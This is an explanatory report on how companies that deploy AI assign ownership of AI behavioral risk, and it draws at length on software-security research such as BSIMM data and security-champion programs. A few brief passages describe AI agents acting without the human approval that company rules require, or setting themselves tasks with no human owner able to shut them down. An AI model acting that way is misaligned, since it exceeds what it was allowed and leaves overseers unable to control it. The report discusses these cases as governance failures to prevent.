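# Who Is Responsible for AI Safety Inside Companies That Deploy AI

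## What it means to own AI behavior inside a company

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer customers, process refunds, draft reports and write software. When one of these systems gives a customer false information or takes an action that nobody approved, someone inside the organization has to notice, stop it and answer for the result. The person responsible differs from company to company, and some companies have never decided who it is. Companies faced the same question years earlier with software security. They placed security-minded people inside product teams, set up central teams of specialists and built automatic checks into developers' tools, and they could use any of these approaches for AI as well.

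A *deploying organization* is a company or public body that uses an AI system in its products or its own work, whether or not it trained the model. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a similar term, "deployer", as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. It defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds a chatbot on a rented model and runs it on its own website can be both.

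*AI behavioral risk* is the risk that an AI system says or does something harmful, false or unauthorized while running as built. This excludes crashed servers and stolen passwords. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives examples involving agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. An agent might book an appointment for the wrong date, or go ahead without the human approval that company rules require. A data leak is a behavioral failure if an agent discloses customer records because it failed to recognize them as sensitive, but not if a thief exploits an ordinary security flaw to copy them from an unpatched server.

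### Three parts of ownership

Owning AI behavior means answering for a failure, being able to detect it, and having the authority to stop or fix the system. Different people can hold these three parts of ownership.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in advanced AI, limits authority to people who can stop the system. Being able to recommend a halt, request a delay or publish concerns is not enough. The paper treats accountability separately. If a company deploys a system despite a serious warning and harm follows, a named person or body, not just "the organisation", should have owned that decision.

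Finding flaws in an AI system depends more on access and knowledge than on rank, and nobody has complete access or knowledge. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, assumes that developers and deployers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings its developers never considered. Outsiders who find a flaw often cannot tell where to report it.

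Some companies deliberately divide the parts of ownership between teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes this arrangement at Microsoft, where a red team (staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses) identifies risks and the product teams develop remedies. At PwC Singapore, according to IMDA, the "use case owner" of a report-drafting system remains accountable for its responsible use, while a central AI unit builds it and watches for changes in the underlying model. Such a division can work well, but it fails when the person accountable for the system hears of a problem too late, or when the person who sees the problem cannot reach anyone who can turn the system off. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared this kind of failure, in which agents keep setting themselves tasks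 and have no clear human owner to shut them down.

In the United Kingdom, a business is responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that this kind of liability gives organizations a reason to take care, and that the deployer owns the deployment. But it adds that the organization has to turn its liability into working arrangements before the system acts, or accountability will come mainly after something has gone wrong. A system that can move money needs a good deal more of this preparation than one that can only read information, which may need little.

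### A refund the policy does not allow

Take an invented retailer with a support assistant on its website. The retailer accepts unopened goods within 30 days. A customer writes that she opened a coffee machine 45 days ago, that it works, and that she no longer wants it. The assistant replies that she will receive a full refund within five working days. It has no access to the payment system, so no money moves, and the next day she contacts the support desk with a screenshot. In a company with a fairly common structure, ownership of that failure might look like this:

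| Who | Answers for | Chance of detecting it | Power to stop or fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The assistant's design and testing | Good, if someone reads conversations | Can change instructions and workflow, or withdraw the assistant |
| Platform team | The shared AI service | Holds the logs but may not know the returns policy | Can add a block, change the model version or cut off access |
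| Central security team | Protection against attacks | Low | Depends on whether its mandate covers behavior |
| Legal and privacy staff | Their own advice | Usually after a complaint | Can object; rarely control the system |
| Executive sponsor | The decision to deploy | Low, unless staff escalate | Can order a shutdown |
| Support agent | The conversation with this customer | High | Can settle one case, perhaps with approval |
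| Model supplier | What its contract covers | Very low | Can change the model, but not the retailer's policy |

The support agent is the first to learn of a problem with the AI assistant but has the least power to fix it. She may settle one customer's complaint about a promise the assistant made while it makes the same promise to someone else. She may also take the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with an AI system can make the employee seem mainly responsible, even without good reason. The paper's examples are decisions such as lending and hiring, so applying the warning to a support desk is an inference, but a small one, because the customer is angry and the agent is the only other person in the conversation.

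The product team could have found the error earlier. It wrote the assistant's instructions and chose which policy documents the assistant can consult. IMDA makes teams like this one responsible for testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The CMA, which also uses refunds as an example, recommends that someone with suitable experience regularly review the assistant's exchanges with customers and quickly refine its prompts and workflows when an exchange goes wrong. If the retailer has given nobody time for this review, the product team may not learn about a fault it has the authority to fix.

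The platform team runs the shared software that connects all of the company's products to a model. It could install a guardrail, software around a model that blocks or alters its inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail that blocked every promise of money would have stopped this promise, but it would also have blocked every correct promise to a customer whose machine arrived broken. To write a better rule, the platform team needs the returns policy and someone who understands its exceptions.

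The central security team hardly notices the incident because the customer didn't attack anything. Legal staff can advise on whether the retailer must honor the promise. Privacy staff may, for good reasons, limit who can read customer conversations, which makes bad promises harder to find. The executive sponsor, the senior manager who approved the assistant and pays for it, is the natural candidate for the named person that *Who Can Say No?* describes. But the sponsor probably learns of the problem only when complaints accumulate.

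The model supplier, which trained the model and provides it to the retailer, cannot see the order and may never see the conversation. The retailer knows little about how the supplier trained the model. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that model developers may lack data about real use, and that the companies building on their models have limited insight into earlier design decisions. A contract can divide the costs between the supplier and the retailer, but under the CMA's guidance the retailer is still responsible for how it treated its customer.

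### What security can and cannot teach

Software security has produced three arrangements that a company could apply to the refund problem.

The specialists on a *central security team* set policy and provide security services to all development teams. An equivalent team for AI might test the assistant before release and refuse to approve it until it answered refund questions correctly.

A *champion* is a member of a product team who also takes on security, or AI safety, for that team. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into fast-moving software development, describes champions as a link between their team and the security specialists. It notes that programmers are less likely to see a teammate as an outsider holding up their work. At the retailer, the champion might be the engineer who asks what the assistant does on day 31.

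*Shifting left* means moving checks earlier in development, usually into the tools developers already use. For example, a company could run an evaluation (a repeatable test of how an AI system behaves on chosen inputs) whenever someone edits the assistant's instructions. The evaluation would run a set of refund questions through the assistant and block the edit if the answers broke policy.

Software security is a useful comparison for responsible AI work, meaning company work on the fairness, safety, transparency and accountability of AI systems, because the two face similar pressures, including a shortage of specialists. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams drew on the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study that has recorded companies' security activities since 2008. Across 211 companies, the medians were 800 developers, six people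 on the central security team and zero security champions. Synopsys, reporting on a later edition with a different group of companies, counted 11,100 security professionals to 270,000 developers, about one to 24. The studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed too.

Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company. A data breach exposes customers, and an incorrect refund promise misleads one. Recital 13, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. Responsible AI work and security work also compete with shipping. More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention companies giving responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022)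 describes a "shared ownership problem", in which developers are unwilling to take on security and nobody is clear about who owns it.

The fit is poorer in other respects, starting with how the systems work. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, contrasts explicit instructions written by people with probabilistic rules that a system learns from data. Because of those probabilistic rules, an AI system can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. If the assistant has a 1% chance of making a false promise in each conversation about late returns, independently of the others, a test of 50 such conversations will show no error about 60% of the time. The retailer would need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A single test run without errors may be decent evidence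 that a conventional software bug is gone, but it is weak evidence that the assistant has stopped making false promises.

A team that finds a flaw in its own code can rewrite it, but a deploying organization often cannot change the model it rents, so it works around the flaw with new instructions, guardrails, narrower permissions or a different supplier. Security teams have some experience of this with purchased software. But a model supplier's update can also change behavior that the retailer has already tested, even if no one at the retailer has changed the assistant, so an evaluation from March may be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves in June.

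Security work usually starts by imagining an adversary and asking what that person could reach, but an AI system can produce harmful output without one. The customer with the coffee machine, for example, asked an honest question. For this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues have their red team play ordinary users who run into failures by accident, as well as adversaries.

The hardest difference is that "correct behavior" is often undefined. Almost everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to read another customer's order, but it is much harder to agree on what a generative system should say. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle even to define "fair output" for such a system. The refund is an easy case because the retailer has a written policy. It is less clear how hard the assistant should try to talk a customer out of a return, or when it should mention a legal right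 she has not asked about. Someone has to settle these questions before a champion, a central team or an automatic check can test the assistant's answers, and a security specialist has no special qualification to settle them.

AI flaws overlap with ordinary security flaws, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* leaves open whether they are a distinct category. Some are familiar security failures reached by a new route, such as when an attacker gets a company's systems to run hostile code. The lessons of security apply best to those cases and least well to a mistaken promise made by an AI system.

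### Three grades of evidence

Claims that one of these arrangements "works" rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. The weakest is evidence of *adoption*, which shows only that a company carried out an activity. BSIMM measures adoption. According to Weir and colleagues, its assessors conduct about 20 interviews at a company and judge whether staff perform each activity well enough to earn credit. But a company can hold reviews and fill in forms without changing what it releases. Deng and colleagues call governance "symbolic compliance" when it satisfies a regulator's expectations but leaves practice or risk much as before.

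*Findings* are stronger because they show that the activity turned up real problems, as when the retailer's evaluation catches 12 false refund promises before launch. The count still needs careful interpretation, because a high one can come from a thorough test or a bad assistant, and the problems found may not have been fixed.

The strongest grade is *reduced harm*. For the retailer, that would mean fewer customers receiving false promises per 10,000 conversations than in a similar period, or with a similar assistant, without the check. A fall in complaints would not be enough, since customers may be misled as often but complain less. This evidence is hard to collect because companies tend to change several things at once and many misled customers never report it. Research on responsible AI work was mostly not designed to supply it. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106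 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

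## How security work spread through companies

BSIMM is the longest-running record of who does security work inside companies. It began in 2008 with nine firms. By April 2020 it had covered 211 companies and the work of about 675,000 software developers. Its assessors visited 141 of the companies once and the other 70 between two and five times, for a total of 322 assessments.

Weir and colleagues used these records to study central security teams in the article that supplied the staffing figures above. In 2021 Weir, Migues and colleagues used them to study developers in *Infiltrating Security into Development*. Their results are relevant to the common belief that when companies shift left, developers take over the security work and the central team has less to do.

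### How an assessment works

An assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time. The assessors interview the head of the central security team, some of its members, and people in other jobs who carry out security tasks or have to follow security rules. They decide whether to give the company credit for each of 121 activities, and check their decisions against those about other companies. To earn credit under Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), which covers 130 companies, an activity has to reach enough of the organization, be formal enough to repeat consistently, and go deep enough to manage the risk. The company then receives a scorecard that compares it with similar companies.

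In the five years to 2020, assessors found basic host and network protection in 89% of assessments, but tests that imitate someone abusing the product in only 1%. All 121 activities in the model are standing arrangements of some kind. Fixing bugs is not on the list because companies are assumed to do it already.

Two of the researchers independently classified every activity from its description to separate central work from developers' work. Their agreement was poor at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They discussed their differences, classified everything again and reached 0.89. The final lists have 73 activities for the central team and 43 for development teams, which include testers and operations staff. Five activities are on neither list.

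One cause of the early disagreement was work that specialists and developers do together, which the researchers decided to keep off the developers' list. As a result, the data miss part of any real handover from specialists to developers. Some BSIMM descriptions don't specify who performs the activity, so if a company's specialists hand one of those activities to developers, the company keeps its credit and the records don't change.

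### Six specialists for 800 developers

The medians given earlier, 800 developers and six central specialists, work out to one specialist for every 133 developers. This ratio is approximate because the two medians may come from different companies.

If the retailer with the refund assistant had these numbers and its developers worked in teams of eight, it would have 100 teams, or about 17 per specialist. If the six specialists each spent 1,700 hours a year only talking to developers, every developer would get about 15 minutes a week. The median company in the BSIMM data also had 175 applications, or about 29 per specialist. A specialist who reviewed each of them once a year could spend seven or eight working days on each, with no time left to write policy, train anyone or respond to an incident. The retailer would need 100 champions to put one in every team, but only the top tenth of companies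 had 78 or more.

Published staffing ratios differ considerably depending on the averaging method. *Four Software Security Findings* (McGraw, 2016) described an earlier group of 78 companies with 1,084 central specialists and 287,006 developers, or one specialist to 265 developers. Averaging the companies' individual ratios gave 1.51%, or about one to 66 (the article prints 75). Individual companies ranged from one specialist for every six developers to one for more than 3,000. The average of ratios shows more specialists per developer because a small company with two or three specialists counts as much as a bank with thousands of developers. Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) gives averages of one to 73 and one to 75 for two later editions. A large company that uses those averages as a benchmark is probably comparing itself with much smaller ones.

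Synopsys, an earlier publisher of BSIMM, counted 11,100 "security professionals" and 270,000 developers, a ratio of one to 24. According to Black Duck, the 11,100 consisted of about 3,600 central specialists and 7,500 champions, who also have another job to do. Without the champions, the ratio is one to 75. Fifty of the 130 companies had no champions, and the median among the other 80 was 40.

Companies have kept their central teams more consistently than their groups of champions. Weir and colleagues found that many of the 70 companies with repeat assessments had created or abandoned a group of champions between assessments. None had clearly given up its central team, but BSIMM only assesses companies that have one, so a company that disbanded its team would not have been assessed again. Central teams grew substantially between 2016 and 2018, then stayed about the same size or shrank slightly.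 Champion groups became larger and more common over the later years.

### Both sides did more

Weir and colleagues tested whether security work had simply moved from central teams to developers, in which case central activity should have fallen as developer activity rose. They followed three measures over time: the share of possible activities that central teams carried out for developers, the share they carried out for management, and the share that developers carried out themselves. All three rose from about 2017, though central services to developers grew somewhat more slowly than the other two. Weir and colleagues concluded that responsibility was "shifting everywhere within the organization".

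When a development team adds a new check, it often creates work for people outside the team. If developers start scanning their code automatically, someone has to choose the scanner, write its rules, decide who may ignore a warning and explain the results to people who have never seen them. The records fit this explanation, since the share of central teams that assigned mentors for code-review tools rose by 17 percentage points in about four years, to 40%.

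On the developers' side, Weir and colleagues found that activities that prevent flaws roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020, and activities that detect them rose by about 30%. The researchers had predicted steady growth from 2008 onwards, but average activity drifted down until about 2015. They chose their test of the later rise after seeing that pattern, so these figures need some caution.

The early decline may reflect a change in which companies took part. The first to join were probably enthusiasts, and less advanced companies followed. InformIT, describing the second edition of BSIMM, reports a median of 13 central specialists across 30 companies, more than twice the later figure of six. Changing membership could also explain some of the later growth, although the companies' size and industry seem to have been steadier after 2015.

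Companies with two assessments provide a better test, because each can be compared with itself. The 2023 edition includes 49 of them, with an average of almost three years between visits:

| Activity | Companies at first assessment | Companies at second assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or expanding a group of champions | 13 | 37 |
| Reviewing security standards through a set process | 14 | 28 |
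| Using automated code-review tools | 28 | 44 |
| Requiring code review on all projects | 13 | 26 |
| Reviewing code when an opportunity arises | 32 | 29 |

The first two rows are central activities and the next two are developer activities, so both kinds grew within the same companies. The total number of activities rose in 44 of the 49. However, these companies had paid to take part again, and participants use their scorecards to plan improvements, so some of the rise may come from companies working towards the activities BSIMM counts.

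The counts also don't measure hours. If a central team adds a monthly standards meeting but halves the time it spends reading code, its count goes up even though it may be working fewer hours. So the data are good evidence that central teams took on a wider range of work, but much weaker evidence that they did more work in total.

### What central teams took up

The activities that grew most among central teams were mainly about rules, suppliers and executives. Weir and colleagues compared assessments from 2015–16 with assessments from 2019–20:

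| Central team activity | 2015–16 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Running a standards review board | 27% | 52% |
| Writing standard security terms for supplier contracts | 12% | 37% |
| Covering security when new staff join | 12% | 37% |
| Publishing the company's security process | 52% | 72% |
| Educating executives about software security | 46% | 63% |
| Reviewing code when an opportunity arises | 57% | 53% |
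| Using a list of the company's worst bugs to drive change | 20% | 9% |

Eight of the ten activities that grew most served management at least in part, compared with 31 of all 73 central activities (about 42%). One example of the new kind of work is a standards review board, whose members can decide what every team must do and which exceptions to allow without reading any team's code.

Weir and colleagues therefore recommend that central teams leave the technical side of security to development teams and their champions, and concentrate on matters that affect the whole organization, such as standards, onboarding and the use of open-source software. They suggest that champions will need the detailed knowledge of vulnerabilities that security qualifications test, while central specialists will need to be good at negotiating, training and measurement.

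The evidence that central teams were giving up technical work is weak. The share of them reviewing code fell by only four points, and more than half still did so in 2019–20. Seven of the ten largest declines were two points or less. The decline in code review doesn't appear to have continued. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, in the edition after BSIMM14, covers 121 companies and puts opportunistic code review at 66%. By then the activity's title no longer mentioned the central team, so developers or champions may have done some of those reviews. The growth in standards work looks more durable, at 58% in the same edition.

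Some companies also changed who the central team reports to. In 31 of the 130 companies in BSIMM14, the team reported through a product executive or a product security manager. Black Duck connects this with companies that sell products customers will use for years in places the seller cannot control. The change could matter as much for ownership as any activity on the list, because a team that reports to the head of products is closer to the person who decides whether to ship, though it is also closer to the pressure to ship.

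### Prevention came later

The study of developers sorted their 43 activities into three types. Sixteen are prevention activities, which make developers less likely to introduce flaws. Twenty are detection activities, which find flaws that developers have already introduced. Seven are response activities, which deal with flaws found after release.

An assessment records what a company is doing that day but not when it started, so the researchers again used the 70 companies with repeat visits. For each pair of successive assessments, they calculated what share of each type of activity in the later assessment was new. A higher share means that companies tend to adopt that type later. The share was nine percentage points higher for prevention than for detection. The difference is small, and with a standard deviation of 26 points, many companies must have shown the opposite pattern. The researchers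 found no reliable difference between detection and response.

Weir and colleagues suggest that the reason is money. A team that finds 40 flaws can show its manager the list, but a team that prevents them has no list and can make its case only after the company has seen what flaws cost. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because the assessors did not record why companies adopted anything. A product team at the retailer would have the same trouble getting money to prevent false refund promises before anyone had counted them.

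Developers' activities also tended to cluster by occupation. For each pair of activities, the researchers divided the number of assessments in which both appeared by the number in which at least one did, and used the results to find clusters. Twelve common activities formed a tight group, including external penetration testing (paying outsiders to attack the software) and tracking bugs until someone fixes them. Most of the smaller clusters matched a job. Companies that used a standard way to describe a system's architecture often also reviewed the design of their high-risk applications, and software architects do both tasks. Companies that published secure installation guides often also signed their code to prove where it came from, and the staff who manage releases do both.

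From these clusters, Weir and colleagues infer that people in particular jobs drive security activity about as much as the central team does. They therefore advise anyone who wants more advanced practices to work directly with architects, release managers and penetration testers. But activities that belong to the same job may occur together even if nobody in that job introduced them. When the researchers looked at which activities companies had *started* together, they found only three clusters and could explain just one, a group of practices for cloud hosting.

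If the inference is right, however, a company planning for AI should look beyond engineers. Whoever maintains the returns policy might be best placed to start checking refund promises, and that person is unlikely to be on the central security team or to have the title of champion.

### Do more security people lead to more security activity?

Companies with more security people tend to carry out more security activities. Using 190 assessments since 2015, Weir and colleagues compared the share of the 73 central activities each company carried out with its combined number of central specialists and champions. They used the logarithm of that number, so growing from five people to ten counts the same as growing from 50 to 100. The correlation was 0.69, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

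This relationship explains about 48% of the variation between companies, not 69% as the article says, because the proportion explained is the square of the correlation, which is 0.69. The relationship is still strong for companies in such different industries, and Weir and colleagues give it as one reason to make the group of champions "as extensive as possible". But a correlation like this could arise in several ways without champions causing anything.

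The cause could run in the opposite direction. A company that already trains its developers, publishes standards and holds security events needs more people to run all of it, and it meets volunteers at those events. The measure also raises the correlation slightly, because at least three of the 73 activities it counts consist of recruiting or training champions.

Black Duck's 2023 edition contradicts itself on whether champions programs raise scores. Companies with champions scored 25% higher on average than companies without, and the executive summary says that deciding to run a champions program has "a measurable impact" on scores. But an appendix correctly acknowledges that there is not enough data to tell cause from effect. It also shows that older security programs have both higher scores and more champions, which we would expect if companies simply improve their scores and add champions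 as they gain experience.

Company size is another explanation. The number of developers alone had a correlation of 0.49 with central activity, which accounted for about 24% of the variation. Large companies have more products, more regulators and more customers who ask about security, so they have reasons both to hire specialists and to do more kinds of security work. The number of developers per security person, a better measure of how thinly the specialists are spread, had a correlation of only 0.25 and accounted for about 6% of the variation.

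McGraw's comparison of the highest and lowest scorers shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The 11 companies with the highest scores averaged 10,000 developers, 29 central specialists and 118 champions, and their security programs were almost seven years old. The bottom 11 averaged 600 developers, 3.4 specialists and no champions, and their programs were just over a year old. Dividing the averages gives one central specialist for every 345 developers at the top companies and one for every 176 at the bottom. When champions are counted along with specialists, the top companies had better coverage. These figures fit equally well with the view that champions help and the view that large companies with old programs end up with both champions and high scores.

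Finally, all of these companies chose to take part. BSIMM accepts only companies that have a central team and will pay for an assessment. Of the 107 publicly named participants, 55 were on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, and 79% of all participants were based in the Americas. Managers who buy an assessment probably support security already, and that support could produce both the headcount and the activity. Weir and colleagues say they cannot justify extending their conclusions to other kinds of organization. Outsiders cannot check the calculations because the company data are confidential. Migues, who helped create BSIMM, co-wrote both studies while working at Synopsys.

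Even a proven link between champions and activity would not show whether the activity prevents flaws or harm, because BSIMM records only the activity. Weir and colleagues reason that the most widely used activities are probably the most cost-effective, but companies also adopt activities because a law, an auditor or a large customer requires them. For example, identifying obligations to protect personal data is among the most common central activities, at 86%, and the law is enough to explain that.

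Studies that track security failures are more informative, but few exist. Weir and colleagues cite a study by Kwon and Johnson of 2,386 healthcare organizations, which found that investing in security before an incident was associated with fewer later failures than investing in response to one. That result is about the timing of investment and does not show whether a central team, a champion or a developer should do the work.

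### BSIMM16 and a view from German companies

The newest edition, BSIMM16, appeared in early 2026. Black Duck (2026) reports that it covers 111 organizations with 223,700 developers and about 91,200 applications. For the first time, the model's structure did not change from the previous edition. Black Duck sells application security products and BSIMM assessments, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as urgent and BSIMM as the remedy.

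According to the announcement, AI has overtaken every other influence on companies' security priorities. The evidence is a 10% rise in teams that use attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities, a 12% rise in the use of risk rankings to decide where AI-written code is safe to deploy, and a 10% rise in custom rules for automated code review. These percentages mean very little because Black Duck does not give the starting figures. In the previous edition, 24 of 121 companies, or about 20%, used custom rules. If the share rose by a tenth, it is now about 22%, or 24 of the 111 companies in the group, which is almost no change. If it rose by ten percentage points, about 33 companies now use them, which is a considerable increase.

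Companies use these activities to check whether AI-written code contains security flaws and whether attackers are using AI. Neither check would catch AI behavioral risks, such as an assistant promising a refund against company policy. According to a separate Black Duck article, leading organizations are adding AI to their existing security programs and applying the controls they already have, such as design review and policy enforcement. If other companies do the same, central security teams will become responsible for some AI risks by default. Their existing controls were built for attacks and insecure code, and nothing in the BSIMM16 announcement indicates that anyone has extended them to what AI systems say to customers.

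BSIMM also cannot describe companies without a central team. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 managers, architects and developers at a more ordinary group of 12 German companies, five of them small or medium-sized. The interviewees described 13 kinds of difficulty. They mentioned the complexity of security most often, 12 times, and also commonly complained about the cost of security measures and the extra workload.

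Three mentions concerned the separation of responsibilities between departments. One architect described a customer whose policy was to share information only with people who needed it, so teams could not learn from each other's solutions. Others described security work falling to people who had no training for it. A manager at a software company with more than 1,000 employees said it had no expert in the field and that its staff had learned what they knew "on the side". Mattukat and colleagues found that employees in this position usually become badly overworked and have less time for their original jobs.

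The researchers interviewed only 19 people, whom they found through professional contacts and referrals, so the study cannot show how common any of this is. But the interviewees described a burden that a BSIMM scorecard leaves out. A company can get credit for spreading security work into its development teams whether it gave developers training and time to do the work or added it to jobs that were already full.

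## Champions inside product teams

Companies have different names for champions. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, calls them Security Guardians, and the Norwegian software company Visma calls them security engineers.

Every new AWS service has to pass a security review before launch, and the number of products grew faster than the number of reviewers. AWS therefore trained developers as champions to deal with problems earlier, so that products would reach the reviewers with fewer of them.

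A champion can also persuade a team with other priorities. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (Jaatun and Cruzes, 2021), a case study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, observes that agile teams, which release software in short cycles, often neglect security because they can't see how it matters to their project. The paper treats security work as an innovation that needs someone inside the team to promote it.

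Familiarity with the product helps too. Automatic code scanners raise false alarms, and *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* notes that a team needs someone who knows enough to recognize them. At the retailer with the refund assistant, a champion on the product team would probably know which policy page the assistant reads and who edits it, while a central specialist responsible for 17 teams probably would not.

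### Volunteers and appointees

Visma wanted volunteers as security champions but could not always get them. *Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma* (Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen, 2020) describes the program when the company had about 300 self-managed teams, each of which had to choose at least one champion. If nobody volunteered, the manager appointed someone based on seniority or security experience. Appointees were generally less interested in security or knew less about it, and some found the introduction to the role overwhelming. *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 73 champions at Visma and included 11 interviews, also found that volunteers and appointees had different motivations and described their tasks differently.

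The consultancy Forrester also favors volunteers. Its *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* (2026) reports that 83% of effective programs rely on them. Without a comparable figure for ineffective programs, which might be just as high, this is limited evidence that volunteers make programs more effective.

Volunteers tend to come from teams that already care about security, which can leave other teams without a champion. The UK Health Security Agency, a public body, avoids this by requiring every delivery team to nominate at least one champion and give that person time and training (*Security champions*, 2025). But this rule probably produces more of the reluctant appointees that Visma had trouble with.

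### Training and time

New champions at Visma begin with a long questionnaire about their product's security. Many of the concepts are new to them, and they learn a lot by working out the answers. They can then join a shared chat channel and an online meeting every two weeks. Visma also runs a one-day course each year in which developers study ten common web vulnerabilities in the morning and practice attacking software in the afternoon.

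Staff rated the course highly but wanted more depth, and training was the main topic at every location where Iovan and colleagues held discussions. In 2020, Visma was preparing an introductory package for new champions. In 2023, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues still reported problems with introducing champions to the role, training them and communicating with them.

Some companies ask very little of a new champion. The Norwegian energy company Å Energi tells its developers that an interest in security is "more than enough" to join, but its list of duties describes champions as the security experts in their teams. An interested beginner could become one with good training. Until then, the rest of the team may rely on expertise that the champion doesn't have.

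The time set aside for champions also varies by company. Champions at Visma generally have 20% of their working time for security, or about 32 hours in a 160-hour month. According to AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*, a Guardian spends an average of 3.5 hours a month answering questions and supporting security tasks, plus about four hours on each security review. In a month with one review, that comes to about 7.5 hours, less than a quarter of the time Visma sets aside.

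Even when champions get a generous time allowance, they may not use all of it. Only some of Visma's champions told Iovan and colleagues that they had enough time. Some teams with long backlogs, or without the power to set their own priorities, left part of their security time unused. Where champions or managers could put security tasks first, they sometimes spent more than the 20%.

### Duties and the power to delay a release

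While a team at AWS is still designing a product, a Guardian helps start the threat model, which is an analysis of how someone might attack the product. The Guardian is also the first to check everything the team submits for its security review, including the design documents, the threat model and the results of automatic scans. Security engineers from the central team then do the final review before launch.

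This arrangement splits the three parts of ownership. The product team is accountable for its product's security, the Guardian helps detect problems, and the central team can block the launch until the product team has resolved them. A Guardian worried about a flaw does not have to overrule a manager, because the product cannot skip the review.

Champions elsewhere have less authority. UKHSA expects them to take part in threat modeling, design reviews and incident response, but does not give them the power to delay a release. It rates a team green if its champion is trained and actively engaged, and attends a security meeting at least once a month, so a team could earn that rating even if it ignored its champion's warnings.

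Visma's teams disagreed about what a champion's job was. Some people thought the champion should do all of the team's security work, while others thought the champion should help everyone do a share. Some champions felt they were merely carrying out the central team's policies. Forrester warns that vague and growing duties overload champions, who then lose interest or struggle to do their main jobs.

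How problems are escalated matters as much as the list of duties. At AWS the security team reports directly to the chief executive and meets the company's leaders every week, so a concern raised with the team can reach someone with the power to act. Visma tried to improve escalation by holding nine two-hour sessions, some for champions and others for developers, with 78 participants in total. The organizers stopped when the sessions had produced more topics than the central team could handle. Members of that team said they already knew about some of the problems but had not yet made them a priority.

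Iovan and colleagues saw benefits afterwards, including more requests for help and more open discussion of sensitive cases. However, two of the three researchers worked at Visma, and Cruzes co-wrote all three Norwegian studies described here, so the studies do not independently confirm one another.

### What champions have achieved

In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) followed the appointment of champions in a large e-commerce company with five development teams. They scored each team's security practices with the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) from the nonprofit OWASP and interviewed champions and developers in 15 sessions.

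The five teams varied widely in how far they adopted secure practices. The champions also differed in their security knowledge and commitment to the role, but agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support. Sasse and colleagues concluded that a company needs more than appointed champions to change how it develops software.

All five teams had a champion and worked for the same company, so the variation between them suggests that appointing a champion is not enough by itself. But five teams are too few to show whether the champion's knowledge, the manager's attitude or the team's earlier habits made the difference. The SAMM scores also measure which practices teams have adopted, not how many flaws they release. One of the SAMM questions is whether each development team has a champion, so a company can improve its answers just by appointing some.

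Visma's results have a similar limitation. Teams that were free to put security first reached higher levels on the company's maturity index. But the index gives teams penalty points when they don't carry out the prescribed activities, so a team that makes time for those activities will do well almost by definition.

AWS reports that its security reviews found 22.5% fewer problems of medium or high severity and took 26.9% less time when Guardians took part. It does not explain how it made the comparison. The teams with Guardians may have been more careful from the start, since Guardians are volunteers and AWS began with people who had already shown an interest in security.

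Even if Guardians caused the whole difference, the figures cover only problems found late. A Guardian who catches a flaw before the review reduces the number found in it, which is useful because early repairs are usually cheaper. The saving in review time also excludes the Guardian's own hours. If a Guardian spends four hours on a review and the specialists save 26.9% of theirs, total hours fall only for reviews that would otherwise take specialists about 15 hours or more. AWS might still want Guardians on shorter reviews because specialists are harder to hire than developers.

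A more direct test would compare flaws in finished software from teams with and without champions. Weir, Hermann and Fahl came close to this with Android apps in *From Needs to Actions to Secure Apps?*. In 2019 they invited 55,000 developers to take a survey and received 330 usable responses. They then downloaded respondents' apps and scanned them for three kinds of security problem.

The researchers scored each developer's access to help: zero for none, one for a champion, two for a professional expert and three for both. They compared this score with what developers reported doing and with what the scanners found. The scores for the apps run so that a higher number means fewer problems, which makes a negative correlation bad news:

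| Measure | Correlation with expert or champion support |
|---|---|
| Use of five common security techniques | 0.56 |
| Frequency of security updates | 0.16 |
| Absence of cryptography problems | −0.17 |
| Absence of insecure connections | −0.14 |
| Absence of privacy leaks | −0.09 |

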